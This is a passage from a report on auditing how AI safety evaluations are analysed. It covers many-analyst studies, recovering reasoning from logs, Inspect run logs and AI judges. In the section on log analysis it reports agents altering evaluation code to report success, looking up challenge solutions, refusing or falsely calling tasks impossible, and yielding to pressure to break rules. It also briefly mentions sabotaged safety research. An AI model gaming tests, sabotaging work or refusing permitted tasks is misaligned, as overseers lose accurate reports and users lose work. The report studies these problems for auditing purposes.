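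The percentages are low because the effect of one choice depends on several others, and a formula that includes only one or two at a time can't capture that. Nothing outside the list can affect the results of a multiverse analysis, because each branch is a program run on the same data, and its choices completely determine the answer.

### Seventy-three teams and a list made afterwards

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) studied many more analysts but recorded their work in less detail. They recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. All teams received the same immigration figures and international survey data, which covered 31 countries in up to five years between 1985 and 2016. Each team first reproduced a published study,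 then designed its own tests and submitted a plan before running them. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result.

The teams still disagreed. Of the 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams drew 89 conclusions, because some drew separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and judged that the data could not test it in 12.

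Breznau and colleagues then coded 166 decisions from the submitted models, including the choice of countries, survey questions and estimation method. They also counted characteristics of the teams, such as their expertise, as decisions. They set aside 59 that only one or two teams had made, since a regression can't separate the effect of such a choice from everything else about those teams. They used the other 107 to try to predict the results. Design choices explained 2.6% of the total variation and researchers' characteristics at most 1.2%, while 95.2% remained unexplained. Of the variation between teams, 82.4% was unexplained.

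Breznau and colleagues concluded that a "hidden universe" of small, idiosyncratic decisions lay behind the results. Some of the unexplained variation probably does come from choices that nobody coded, including the 59 they set aside, and an auditor would often care most about those unusual choices. But when Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models from 23 known decisions as a benchmark, those decisions explained only a little over 16% of the variation. No decisions were hidden in the simulation, so the remaining 84% must reflect how the choices combined. Combinations probably also account for a good deal of the 95% left unexplained among the real teams. They did test pairs of choices, but with so few teams they could fit only seven pairs at a time.

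Some teams' results also changed after the organisers failed to reproduce them. Some of the code contained mistakes, and some ran a different model from the one the team had intended. A list coded from the final scripts would record these unintended choices as the team's decisions. DataExplained could expose that kind of mismatch because it keeps each command next to the analyst's account of it.

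### How much variation was there to explain?

Two published letters disputed the size of the problem. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, pointed out that 90% of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, a very small effect by usual standards. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant, so teams with nearly the same estimate could end up in different categories. Mathur and colleagues added that much of the unexplained variation might be ordinary statistical error.

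The point about size is persuasive, but the one about error needs some care. Two teams with the same data can only get different numbers by making different choices, but many of the differences in their results may be no larger than the uncertainty each team would report anyway. An auditor would want to know whether a choice moved a result by more than its margin of error, which a percentage of explained variation doesn't show.

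In *Reply to Mathur et al*, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agreed that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. They also reported that the share of a team's results that were significant was by far the best predictor of its conclusion, although it explained only 25% of the variation. The teams had evidently relied on significance, so tiny numerical differences led to opposite conclusions. Safety evaluations face a similar risk when a small change in a score moves a model across a threshold.

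*A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (Engzell, 2023) argued that the teams had tested several different hypotheses. They could use six measures of policy support and at least two of immigration, and there is no reason why immigration should affect support for pensions and for housing in the same way. Engzell also noted that much of the variation was between models from the same team. *Reply to Engzell* (Breznau and Rinke, 2023) put the variation between teams at 11.2% of the total and stressed that the teams' conclusions still conflicted. Both sides have a point, but the 11.2% means that most of the headline 95% concerns differences among models that the same team ran and reported openly.

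The football study had the same problem. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, reports that sociologists who reanalysed the football study found four different interpretations of its research question and blamed the spread of results on that lack of clarity.

### Prior views and model choices

Before the 73 teams saw any data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The original analysis found no link between the answers and the results, but a later one, *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026), reported a link. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, while teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it lowered support. After adjustment for the researchers' disciplines and experience,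 the gap between the two groups was 0.085, about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates.

The two analyses differ in how they treat the choice of model. Suppose opponents of immigration tend to pick a model that gives negative estimates. A regression that controls for the choice of model compares them only with others who made the same choice, so it finds no effect of their views. Borjas and Breznau argue that the original analysis hid the link between researchers' views and their results in this way. If views affect results through the choice of model, a researcher looking for that link shouldn't control for the choice.

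They then tried to identify the choices responsible. They settled on five:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one measure;
- whether to measure immigration as a share of the population or as a yearly flow;
- whether to model variation between countries and years separately;
- whether to include all the countries;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

The teams had used 58 combinations of these. Borjas and Breznau assigned each combination the average estimate from all the models that used it, then compared the groups using these averages. The gap was 0.058, or 68% of the original 0.085. With another measure of the teams' views, the share was 54%.

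Either share may be too high. Only opponents of immigration used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only supporters used those with the highest. If only one team used a combination, its average is that team's own result, which also reflects every other choice the team made. The method would attribute the effects of those other choices to the five choices in the combination.

The link is also in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the reanalysis, explains that some discipline categories contained only one team. A regression that gives such a category its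 own adjustment fits that team perfectly, so the team adds nothing to the estimate of ideology's effect. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied making a coding error and saw no reason to correct their conclusions.

Both sides had run a multiverse analysis. Borjas and Breznau found a significant effect in 88% of 883 models, using a lenient 10% level. Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant effect in only 3 of 84 models, all close to the original specification. Each side counted the branches it considered reasonable, and they reached opposite conclusions. In a related point from a separate exchange, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) had written in *Reply to Auspurg* that what counts as a justified model is "itself heavily contested". An auditor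 who asks a company for a multiverse analysis should therefore also ask who chose the branches and whether they had seen any results first.

The link between the teams' views and their results is best treated as unproven, because only nine teams opposed immigration and the effect depends heavily on how disciplines are coded. Even if the link is real, the data can't show how it came about. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that they don't know which models the teams tried and discarded, and they suggest an experiment that records every step. DataExplained could record those steps, but its 19 analysts were too few for such a study.

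Habit can also look like preference. In the epidemiology study, the only two analysts who used a particular type of regression worked at the same institute. Neither had an obvious stake in the answer, and they may have both picked up the method there.

### One hundred studies reanalysed

Schweinsberg and Breznau each studied one dataset, so their findings might reflect unusually vague questions. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026) examined one claim from each of 100 randomly sampled studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim in whatever way they thought best. In all, 457 analysts completed 504 reanalyses.

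*Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a summary of the project from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reports that most reanalyses supported the original claim, though often with a different effect size. All of a study's analysts reached the original result in only about a third of cases. These two findings are compatible, because a group of five will often include at least one analyst who disagrees even when each is fairly reliable. If each of the five independently had an 80% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

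Experienced analysts also diverged, so the project's researchers don't attribute the disagreement to a lack of skill. Observational studies held up less well than experiments, probably because their data are more complicated and require more decisions. Safety evaluations are experiments, but they may require as many decisions as observational studies because evaluators write their own tasks and scoring rules.

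### Tracing a difference to a choice

Suppose two teams report different results, and an investigator has the data and a full list of both teams' choices. She can start from one team's analysis, switch a single choice to the other team's option, and run it again. In case A of the grid, a team that measures status by job rank without adjusting for discipline gets −2, and a team that uses citations and adjusts gets 3. Switching the definition of status accounts for 4 of the 5 points of difference, and switching the adjustment accounts for the other 1, whichever change she makes first.

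In case B, the same two teams both report −2, although they differ on both choices. If an analyst switches one choice, the result changes to 2, and if she then switches the other, it returns to −2. She can correctly report what each change would do, but there is no sensible way to say how much each choice contributed to the result. Someone who saw only the matching results would probably conclude that the choices made no difference.

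This kind of rerun is more useful to an auditor than a percentage of explained variation, because the auditor wants to know about one reported result, not about analysts in general. In a safety evaluation, though, changing some choices requires new runs, and a model's outputs vary by chance between runs, so even a complete list of choices would not determine the score exactly.

An auditor with limited time might begin with the definitions. Schweinsberg's analysts decided what "participation" meant, much as an evaluator decides what counts as a successful attack. Under Google DeepMind's rule, for example, only a complete attack counts. Someone could rescore the stored transcripts, without running the model again, under a rule that gives credit for each stage.

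## How much reasoning a reader can recover from a log

An auditor who receives a long record of what a team did, with few reasons attached, can guess at some of the reasons. In *Recovering Reasoning Process From User Interactions* (2009), Dou, Jeong and colleagues measured the accuracy of such guesses. Ten financial analysts searched for fraud while thinking aloud, and four students then tried to reconstruct the analysts' reasoning from the logs alone.

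### Ten fraud analysts and four readers

The analysts had almost ten years' experience on average, and eight of them had trained in fraud detection. They used WireVis, a program developed with Bank of America that displays wire transfers by account, date and keyword, such as a country or a type of goods. The researchers invented 300 transfers and planted nine suspicious cases among them. Each analyst searched for 20 minutes and wrote down on paper each specific transaction they reached, marking it as suspicious, not suspicious or inconclusive.

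WireVis logged every action that changed the display. An entry therefore recorded which keyword an analyst had highlighted, not where the mouse was. The researchers also recorded the screen and the analysts' speech, and used them to write a timeline of each session. They marked three things in it:

- a finding, which is a decision the analyst made after discovering something;
- a strategy, which is the plan that led to it, such as looking for accounts that combine "Mexico" with "Pharmaceutical";
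- a method, which is the steps that carried out the plan, such as filtering by those keywords and opening the accounts.

The four students, whom the researchers call coders, knew WireVis but had no training in fraud detection. They worked from two visual displays of the log, without the video or the speech, and spent about 24 minutes on each analyst. One researcher then compared their notes with the timelines.

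| | Findings | Strategies | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 60% | 60% |
| Noticed but misdescribed | 6% | 22% | 26% |
| Never noticed | 15% | 18% | 14% |
| Correct, after counting false detections | 76% | 55% | 58% |

Dou and colleagues don't publish averages for the two middle rows, but these can be calculated from the scores with partial credit. Giving half a point for each misdescribed item would raise the scores to 82%, 71% and 73%. For methods, that is a gain of 13 percentage points, so coders must have misdescribed about 26%. Many of these descriptions may have been nearly correct, because a coder who named four of the five keywords in a strategy got no credit.

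A false detection is a note about something that never happened. In one case, a coder identified four of an analyst's six findings, missed two and reported two that didn't exist. Counting the false detections lowers the score from four out of six to four out of eight. Such errors were uncommon overall. Counting them lowered the overall score from 79% to 76%, which implies about one invented finding for every 25 real ones, so the coders overlooked or misread many more findings than they made up.

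The score for findings is less impressive than it looks because the researchers didn't ask coders what the analyst had decided. Coders had to notice that the analyst had made a decision, and naming the wrong accounts counted as an error. They could hardly have known the verdicts, which the analysts wrote on paper, outside the log. A reader with similar information about the Gemini cybersecurity test might work out that the team had deliberated over the two shortcuts, but not whether it had counted them.

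The coders also had help that an auditor may lack. They said they usually began by looking for gaps in the timeline. Analysts stopped clicking when they wrote on their sheets, so a gap was a good sign of a finding, and the coders worked backwards from it. In this study the experimenters supplied the sheet and asked for the entries, though analysts at work may also stop to make notes, as Dou and colleagues argue. An evaluator's log also has gaps for lunch, meetings and overnight runs, so a reader would probably find fewer of the decisions in it.

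### Reasoning that leaves no click

The coders did especially badly at recovering the methods of two analysts. The video showed that both analysts had been studying a chart for spikes, which are sudden increases in the size or number of transfers. Looking at a chart leaves no entry in the log, and the coders couldn't see the chart.

Much of an evaluator's work is thinking that a log doesn't record. Someone who reads a transcript and realises that the model is guessing leaves the same trace as someone who scrolls through it and notices nothing. An auditor can reduce the problem by opening the same transcript or chart, if the log identifies the exact version. Dou and colleagues suggest linking the log to video, which would help with ambiguous passages.

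Practice may help too. The more logs the coders had read, the better they did on methods (a correlation of 0.52) and findings (0.37). But all four coders read the logs in the same order, so the later logs may have been easier. Spending longer on a log made no clear difference.

The fraud analysts also had no reason to mislead anyone. In November 2026, Shenoy and colleagues reported that auditors with full records of AI safety research projects did poorly at telling honest projects from sabotaged ones.

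### Analysts reading their own logs

The obvious alternative to reading a log is to ask the people who did the work. Lipford, Stukes and colleagues, in *Helping Users Recall Their Reasoning Process* (2010), tested how much analysts remember. In the first of two studies, they interviewed ten analysts, apparently the same ten, straight after the 20-minute search, with only the analysts' sheets as reminders. The analysts described 23 strategies correctly and guessed at two. Of the 27 methods they described, they got one fully right, 21 partly right and five wrong.

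The analysts remembered what they had set out to do but not how they had reached their findings. They put steps in the wrong order, left out dead ends and couldn't say whether their strategy had changed. One remembered an abnormal spike but forgot the odd combination of three keywords that had led her to the transaction. A team that writes up its decisions at the end of a two-week evaluation will presumably remember less.

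About a year later, the researchers repeated the exercise with ten participants, two of whom had taken part before. This time, after the unaided interview, they showed each participant a timeline of their own log. One participant began to deny having recorded anything under pharmaceuticals, then noticed that he had. Others pointed out false starts they had not mentioned before. Participants gave an average of five reasons each without being asked for any. For example, one had looked at transport together with car parts because the combination suggested a garage that strips stolen cars.

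Lipford and colleagues checked these reasons against what the participants had said while working. They found no contradictions but could confirm only about half. The rest may be real memories, or explanations that came to mind when participants saw the log. The study also had no group that was interviewed a second time without the log, so some of the new detail might have come from the second interview alone.

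Participants also spoke more confidently with the log in front of them. The researchers compare the log to a "digital witness", but it can confirm only the participants' actions, not their reasons. An auditor who hears a fluent explanation from someone reading their own log should separate the recorded actions from the stated reasons. DataExplained, which let analysts restore an earlier workspace before explaining it, can also confirm what they did but not why.

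### People can be wrong about their own reasons

The 60% figures measure how far the coders agreed with the researchers' timelines, which relied on what the analysts said. Dou and colleagues call the timelines "ground truth" but concede that they might not perfectly reflect the analysts' thinking. If an analyst explained a click with a plausible story and a coder thought of the same story, the match would count as recovered reasoning even if the story was wrong.

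*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives reason to take that possibility seriously. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer suggested it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

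In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was "Tide". Across eight such tests, the memorised words doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the words as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

People also credited influences that had no effect. Most readers of an extract from a novel thought a description of a messy crib had made it more moving, but readers of a version without the description found the extract just as moving. When the second group was shown the description afterwards, they predicted that it would have made the extract more moving. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would. On this view, their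 explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses. The passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and other influences on a choice may have mattered more than the one under study. The experiments also don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises the literature review as selective and argues that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating agreement between participants and outsiders as evidence that participants lack access to their own reasons, because someone who does know their reasons may well agree with a sensible outsider.

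### Which reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accept most of these findings but reject the conclusion that spoken reports are worthless. In their theory, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. Saying it aloud changes their thinking little, even if they first have to put an image into words. If they are asked about something they never attended to, such as the cause of an action, they have to infer it.

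They find three faults with the questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed:

1. Many could be answered without remembering anything. A participant who hears that he took more electric shock than average, and is asked why, can simply theorise.
2. Researchers often asked too late, when the relevant thoughts had left short-term memory.
3. Some questions had no answer in memory. A participant can't remember why she behaved differently from people in another group, because she never compared herself with them.

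Reports are much more accurate when people describe a current thought. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants stated a rule before placing each card, and the placement contradicted the rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. This shows that reports can be very accurate under good conditions, but evaluators may not match that accuracy because designing a test is much more complex than sorting cards by a stated rule.

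The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, what they plan, and the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon grant that people may not have access to the reasons for their actions. So an evaluator can probably report that she considered excluding a run and had just seen its score, but she may not know whether the score caused her to consider excluding it.

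People also leave things out of their reports. They say less when a task is demanding, and they may carry out a practised step without conscious thought. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's advice that a report is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. Most decision logs would be written, and Ericsson and Simon add that writing may make the gaps worse. In one creativity test, written answers differed markedly from spoken ones in number and character, and people seemed more inclined to evaluate and censor their ideas when writing.

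By these standards, the fraud analysts' reports were fairly good but not ideal. The analysts spoke while working, which avoids the problem of delay. But the experimenters encouraged them to describe their steps and the information they were using, which goes beyond saying what is already in mind. Lipford and colleagues also observed that some analysts struggled to think aloud at all.

### Whether explaining changes the work

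Asking for reasons can also change the decisions under study. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies of this kind of effect. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) summarises their finding that people who only said what they were thinking performed about as well as people who worked in silence, while people who also had to explain their thoughts performed better.

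Thinking aloud can affect performance on particular tasks even if its average effect is close to zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose the better of two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. It made no significant difference to the other two tasks, or to the four combined. Each figure comes from only six people. Still, the result for gambles is hard to reconcile with Ericsson and Simon's theory, which implied that thinking aloud wouldn't change accuracy on that task. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should test whether thinking aloud changes performance on each task instead of relying on theory.

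They also had students describe their thoughts immediately after solving each problem. Compared with reports made during the work, these accounts showed substantial forgetting or invention in all four tasks, so even a very short delay can make an account less accurate.

Double and Birney describe further exceptions. In one study, older adults who simply thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a reasoning test, while younger adults did not improve. Asking people to rate their confidence after each problem improved the scores of those who were confident in their ability and lowered the scores of those who weren't. A decision log with a box for "confidence in this choice" could have similar effects, though nobody appears to have tested this on evaluators.

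Psychologists worry about reactivity because they want to observe undisturbed thinking. An auditor may not mind if a request for reasons makes a team more careful, but the request could also lead the team to choose an option that is easy to defend in writing, such as a standard number of attempts, over an unusual but more informative one. Since either effect could change how the team works, an auditor shouldn't assume that a logged evaluation is typical of unlogged ones.

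### Simulation experts who thought aloud

Safety evaluation is more like building a simulation model than sorting cards. In *Model building in System Dynamics and Discrete-event Simulation* (2008), Tako and Robinson asked ten experts to think aloud for 60 to 90 minutes while simulating the UK prison population. Five used system dynamics, which treats prisoners as a continuous flow, and five used discrete-event simulation, which follows individuals. A researcher sat in the room and told the experts to keep talking if they were silent for more than 20 seconds.

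The researchers divided the transcripts into short passages and assigned each to one of seven topics, such as deciding what belongs in the model, writing it on the computer, or checking it. Assigning topics took judgement, and two rounds of labelling three months apart matched on 81% of passages. A third person later checked the labels, and discussing the differences brought agreement to 90%. All ten experts moved back and forth between topics, although the discrete-event group worked in a more orderly sequence.

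Speech captured work that a log of clicks would have missed. The system dynamics group devoted 35% of their words to deciding what the model should contain, and much of that work would leave no trace on a computer until they started building. They devoted only 24% to writing the model, compared with 42% in the other group. But one of them called writing the model more or less mechanical, and people tend to say little about routine steps, so the word count may understate the time it took. A log of clicks could have measured that time.

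Tako and Robinson also report that all but one of the experts built their models without considering another modelling approach. If so, a log entry listing the approaches they had rejected would have been false. But the evidence is that the experts didn't mention any alternatives, and Duncker's warning applies here, because an expert who quickly dismissed an alternative might never have mentioned it.

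The researchers knew that experts might explain their thoughts to the listener instead of voicing them, so they began each session with practice exercises. Some participants still felt pressured by being observed. *Crowdsourced Think-Aloud Studies* (Cutler, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) suggests how an observer can affect what people say. It compared ten people who tried out interactive charts with an experimenter in the room and 39 who did so alone online. The online group made 38 negative comments about the software, and the laboratory group made three. Several people in the laboratory ran into a delay that online participants complained about, but none of them criticised it. With an auditor in the room, evaluators might be similarly reluctant to criticise their employer's tests.

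Cutler and colleagues also reviewed 67 think-aloud studies of data visualisation and found that only 15 had logged what participants did on the computer. They recommend analysing speech and actions together, since each makes the other easier to interpret.

### Reading a stated reason

Suppose a decision log contains this entry: "Counted both shortcut solves, because the model could probably have solved the challenges as intended." An auditor can treat the entry as a report of what the team did, an argument for the decision, or an account of what caused the decision.

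The report is the easiest to check. If the entry states that two experts read the transcripts first, the access records should show when they opened them. Specific details are better evidence than general assurances. Ericsson and Simon argue that when people are asked whether they solved a problem by dividing it into smaller goals, a bare "yes" proves little, but someone who names a particular goal that fits their recorded moves was probably remembering it. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of the transcript persuaded the experts, not whether they considered the matter carefully.

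The quality of the argument doesn't depend on the team's motives. The auditor could close off the shortcut and run the challenge again. If the model still solves it, the decision was sound, even if the person who made it mainly wanted to finish work sooner.

The cause of a decision is hardest to establish, and asking is unlikely to help. An evaluator who denies that a release date influenced her may be sincere, as the people choosing stockings probably were. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by counting choices, and no single explanation would have revealed it. An auditor can similarly count rulings in a log that covers many decisions. Suppose a team settled 20 disputed scores, and 18 of its rulings made the model look less dangerous. Each ruling might have a reasonable explanation, but if each were equally likely to go either way, 18 or more would make the model look less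 dangerous only about once in 5,000 times.

Real disputes may not be evenly balanced, so the auditor would need a comparison. She could give the same 20 cases to experts who don't know which ruling helps the release, and see how many they decide the same way.

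## What the run logs of AI evaluations already record

An auditor who wants to count a team's rulings on disputed scores needs the original scores and every later change to them. Inspect, the open-source evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can record both. It writes a log file for every task it runs, even if the run crashes or someone interrupts it.

### One log file

The format has well over a hundred fields, which UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes one by one. An auditor would probably start with these:

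| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Task | Name, version, source file, dataset, and the ID of each problem in it |
| Model and scaffold | Model name and settings, scaffold components and their settings, type of test environment |
| Limits | Most messages, tokens, time and money allowed per attempt, and the number of attempts |
| Code | The saved version of the code, whether it had unsaved changes, and the versions of other software it used |
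| Attempts | Every message and tool call, the final output, start and end times, errors, and any limit that stopped the attempt |
| Scores | The score for each attempt, the scoring method and its settings, and the totals |
| Later changes | Edited scores, attempts marked invalid, and settings changed during the run, with a time and an author |

Here is a short invented extract, simplified for reading:

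```
started:        14:00
task:           network_puzzles, version 3
model:          model-x, checkpoint 7
code:           commit 4f2a9c1, dirty: true
attempts:       10 per puzzle
token limit:    2,000,000

14:20  setting changed: token limit 2,000,000 -> 4,000,000
       author: r.ahmed    reason: none

puzzle 7, attempt 4
15:02  tool call: run script (error: command not found)
15:09  answer submitted, score: 0
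17:41  score edited: 0 -> 1
       author: j.lee      reason: "bug in grader"
```

Twenty minutes into this run, somebody doubled the token limit (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave no reason. That afternoon, somebody else changed a score from failure to success, and the log still holds the original score. The log also marks the code as "dirty", which means it contained changes that nobody had saved to its version history. Inspect doesn't record what those changes were, so the auditor couldn't recover the exact code from the commit number.

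According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail, unless the user asks for all of them. The history of changes to a log depends on people's cooperation. In UK AISI's examples, editors type in their own names and can leave the reason blank. The history comes from special editing functions, and users can bypass these by loading a log, altering it and writing it back, so protecting a log against alteration takes further measures.

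UK AISI provides a command that exports a run's configuration from its log, so an auditor could repeat the run as it was or with one setting changed.

### Decisions that leave no entry

Inspect's logs are good evidence of what happened during a run, but many of the decisions an auditor cares about happen before, between or after runs.

The log records which dataset and problems the team used, but it has no field for why they chose that dataset or which others they considered. The header would contain the same kind of information whether the team picked the hardest available test or the most convenient one.

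Discarded runs are easier to trace. Inspect keeps logs of failed runs, and a retry creates a new file and leaves the old one in place, so a discarded run should leave a file unless someone deleted it. But no standard field shows whether a result went into the published report. A team could record this with tags, and UK AISI gives the example of a reviewer replacing "needs_qa" with "qa_passed".

Teams can also discard individual attempts by marking them invalid, and Inspect will automatically rerun them if they belong to a larger set of evaluations. Suppose a model succeeds in half its attempts. If somebody invalidates every success once, for reasons that look plausible one at a time, but no failures, the expected success rate after the reruns drops to 25%. An auditor should therefore compare how often a team invalidated successes with how often it invalidated failures.

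The decision to stop improving a scaffold is harder to find. Each log identifies the scaffold and the version of the code, so a series of logs would show when the team last changed the scaffold, but no entry records the decision to stop or the reason for it. The team may have stopped because three new versions in a row had brought no improvement, or because the release was due on Friday. In the second case, the score is more likely to understate what the model can do.

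Inspect has a place to record the reason when someone overrules a grader. UK AISI's example is "there was a bug in the model grader". That is useful, but it omits how the editor found the bug and whether they looked for it elsewhere. A grader bug will probably affect several attempts, so the auditor can search the logs for the same error and check that the team corrected it everywhere, whether the correction raised or lowered the score.

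### Problems that a score can conceal

Researchers have so far used run logs mainly to study AI models, not the people who test them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gathers cases in which a pass-or-fail score was misleading. Some agents looked up the solutions to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts, and others altered the evaluation code so that it reported success. The evaluator then has to decide how to score such runs. Scores can also be too low. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, an overly strict grading rule led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

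An accurate score can still be a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. On SWE-Bench, a test of fixing software, the projects' maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. Capable agents can also do harm while working on a task. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

The paper's main example is a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. The researchers measured the share of tasks that agents built on 13 models would complete five times out of five. They used the logs to find faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents scored only about 1.6%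 on the faulty tasks.

Dropping tasks that almost every agent fails raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The researchers had started their search with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time. However, the AI models that helped judge each answer weren't shown whether the benchmark had marked it as a pass, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Another team had also already found many of the same faults. Most of the increase is therefore probably justified, but a decision to drop half a test after seeing the scores belongs in a decision log, along with the evidence for each task.

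The logs also showed a difference between two models with similar overall scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules, and GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in.

The paper recommends that analysts decide what they want to establish before analysing logs, because that determines which errors matter. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database is enough to show a danger, so a search for such cases should miss as few as possible, even if it produces false alarms. Showing that a behaviour lowers scores requires accurate labels for runs with and without that behaviour.

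### Checking an automated reader against people

Nobody can read every log of a large evaluation, so evaluators increasingly have software do it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, set out this procedure:

1. Decide what the analysis is for, such as checking that an evaluation worked as intended.
2. Collect the logs in a database.
3. Read some of them, including surprising failures and suspiciously quick successes.
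4. Turn the general question into a specific one about something that would be visible in a log.
5. Build a scanner to search for it. A scanner can be a simple word search or a language model with written instructions.
6. Compare the scanner's labels with labels from people.
7. Use the results to flag particular runs or for statistical analysis.

The researchers' worked example starts with disappointing scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, the agent refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four classes, ranging from no refusal to persistent refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes began solving the challenge instead of classifying the transcript.

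Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a scanner on transcripts from every class, including those in which it found nothing, because otherwise nobody would learn what it misses. If the labels are a matter of judgement, several people should assign them, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers or knowing what the researchers expect. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour, and recall, *R*, is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the scanner flags. The F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), combines the two and is high only if both are high. In a check on 400 transcripts, the refusal scanner had an F1 score of 0.998 and assigned the correct class, out of four, to 99.0% of them.

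Those figures may somewhat overstate the scanner's accuracy. A single researcher labelled the transcripts, on the grounds that refusals are fairly easy to recognise. When the team reviewed the results, they noticed that some models gave up and claimed the challenge was impossible, so they widened one of the definitions to cover this and tested the scanner again on the same transcripts. *Log analysis is necessary* recommends testing on transcripts that nobody has used to refine the instructions, since a scanner tuned on one set will tend to do better on that set. It is also unclear which model produced the result. The text gives GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, although Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole check whenever the model changes.

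In their second step, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs from their database, which makes sense in a study of refusals. An auditor would need to change this step, because they would want to know why a run was incomplete, and particularly whether someone stopped it after seeing the first results.

### Rulings by AI judges

In many evaluations, an AI model also grades the answers. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, complains that a typical evaluation describes the model under test in detail but its judge in a single sentence. Readers seldom learn whether the judge could depart from the scoring instructions or decline to give a verdict, or whether anyone could challenge its verdicts. Epstein also lists verdicts with no logged reason as a common failure.

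Epstein tested how much the grading procedure matters, using 378 player actions from nine games with an automated referee. A player states the chance that an action will work, the referee turns this into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the referee. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. The game's rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to choose its own numbers, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

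Epstein then had two judges rule on all the actions again. The table gives the share of outcomes that changed even though the judge, the action and the die roll were the same:

| Judge | Adjusts a target set by the rules | Sets the target itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Swapping one judge for the other changed the rulings only about three percentage points more often than running the same judge twice, and with nine games that difference could be chance. So the stability of the rulings depended more on how much freedom the judge had than on which of the two models was the judge.

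Most of these changes did not show up in the totals. When a panel of four models replaced the rules, 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures, so 40 outcomes changed but the number of successes rose by only 8. Some conclusions were fragile as a result. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein reran a judge.

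The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show which rulings were better. Epstein also acknowledges that grading AI models' work against written instructions may not work like refereeing a game. Still, an auditor has good reason to ask for a second run of any AI judge. The game's software logged a reason for every ruling, but a judge that reverses itself can presumably give a plausible reason both times.

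Epstein proposes that evaluators publish a statement with eight items:

- how much freedom the judge had;
- its exact version and settings;
- the scoring instructions;
- how often different judges agreed;
- how much of the score depended on the judge;
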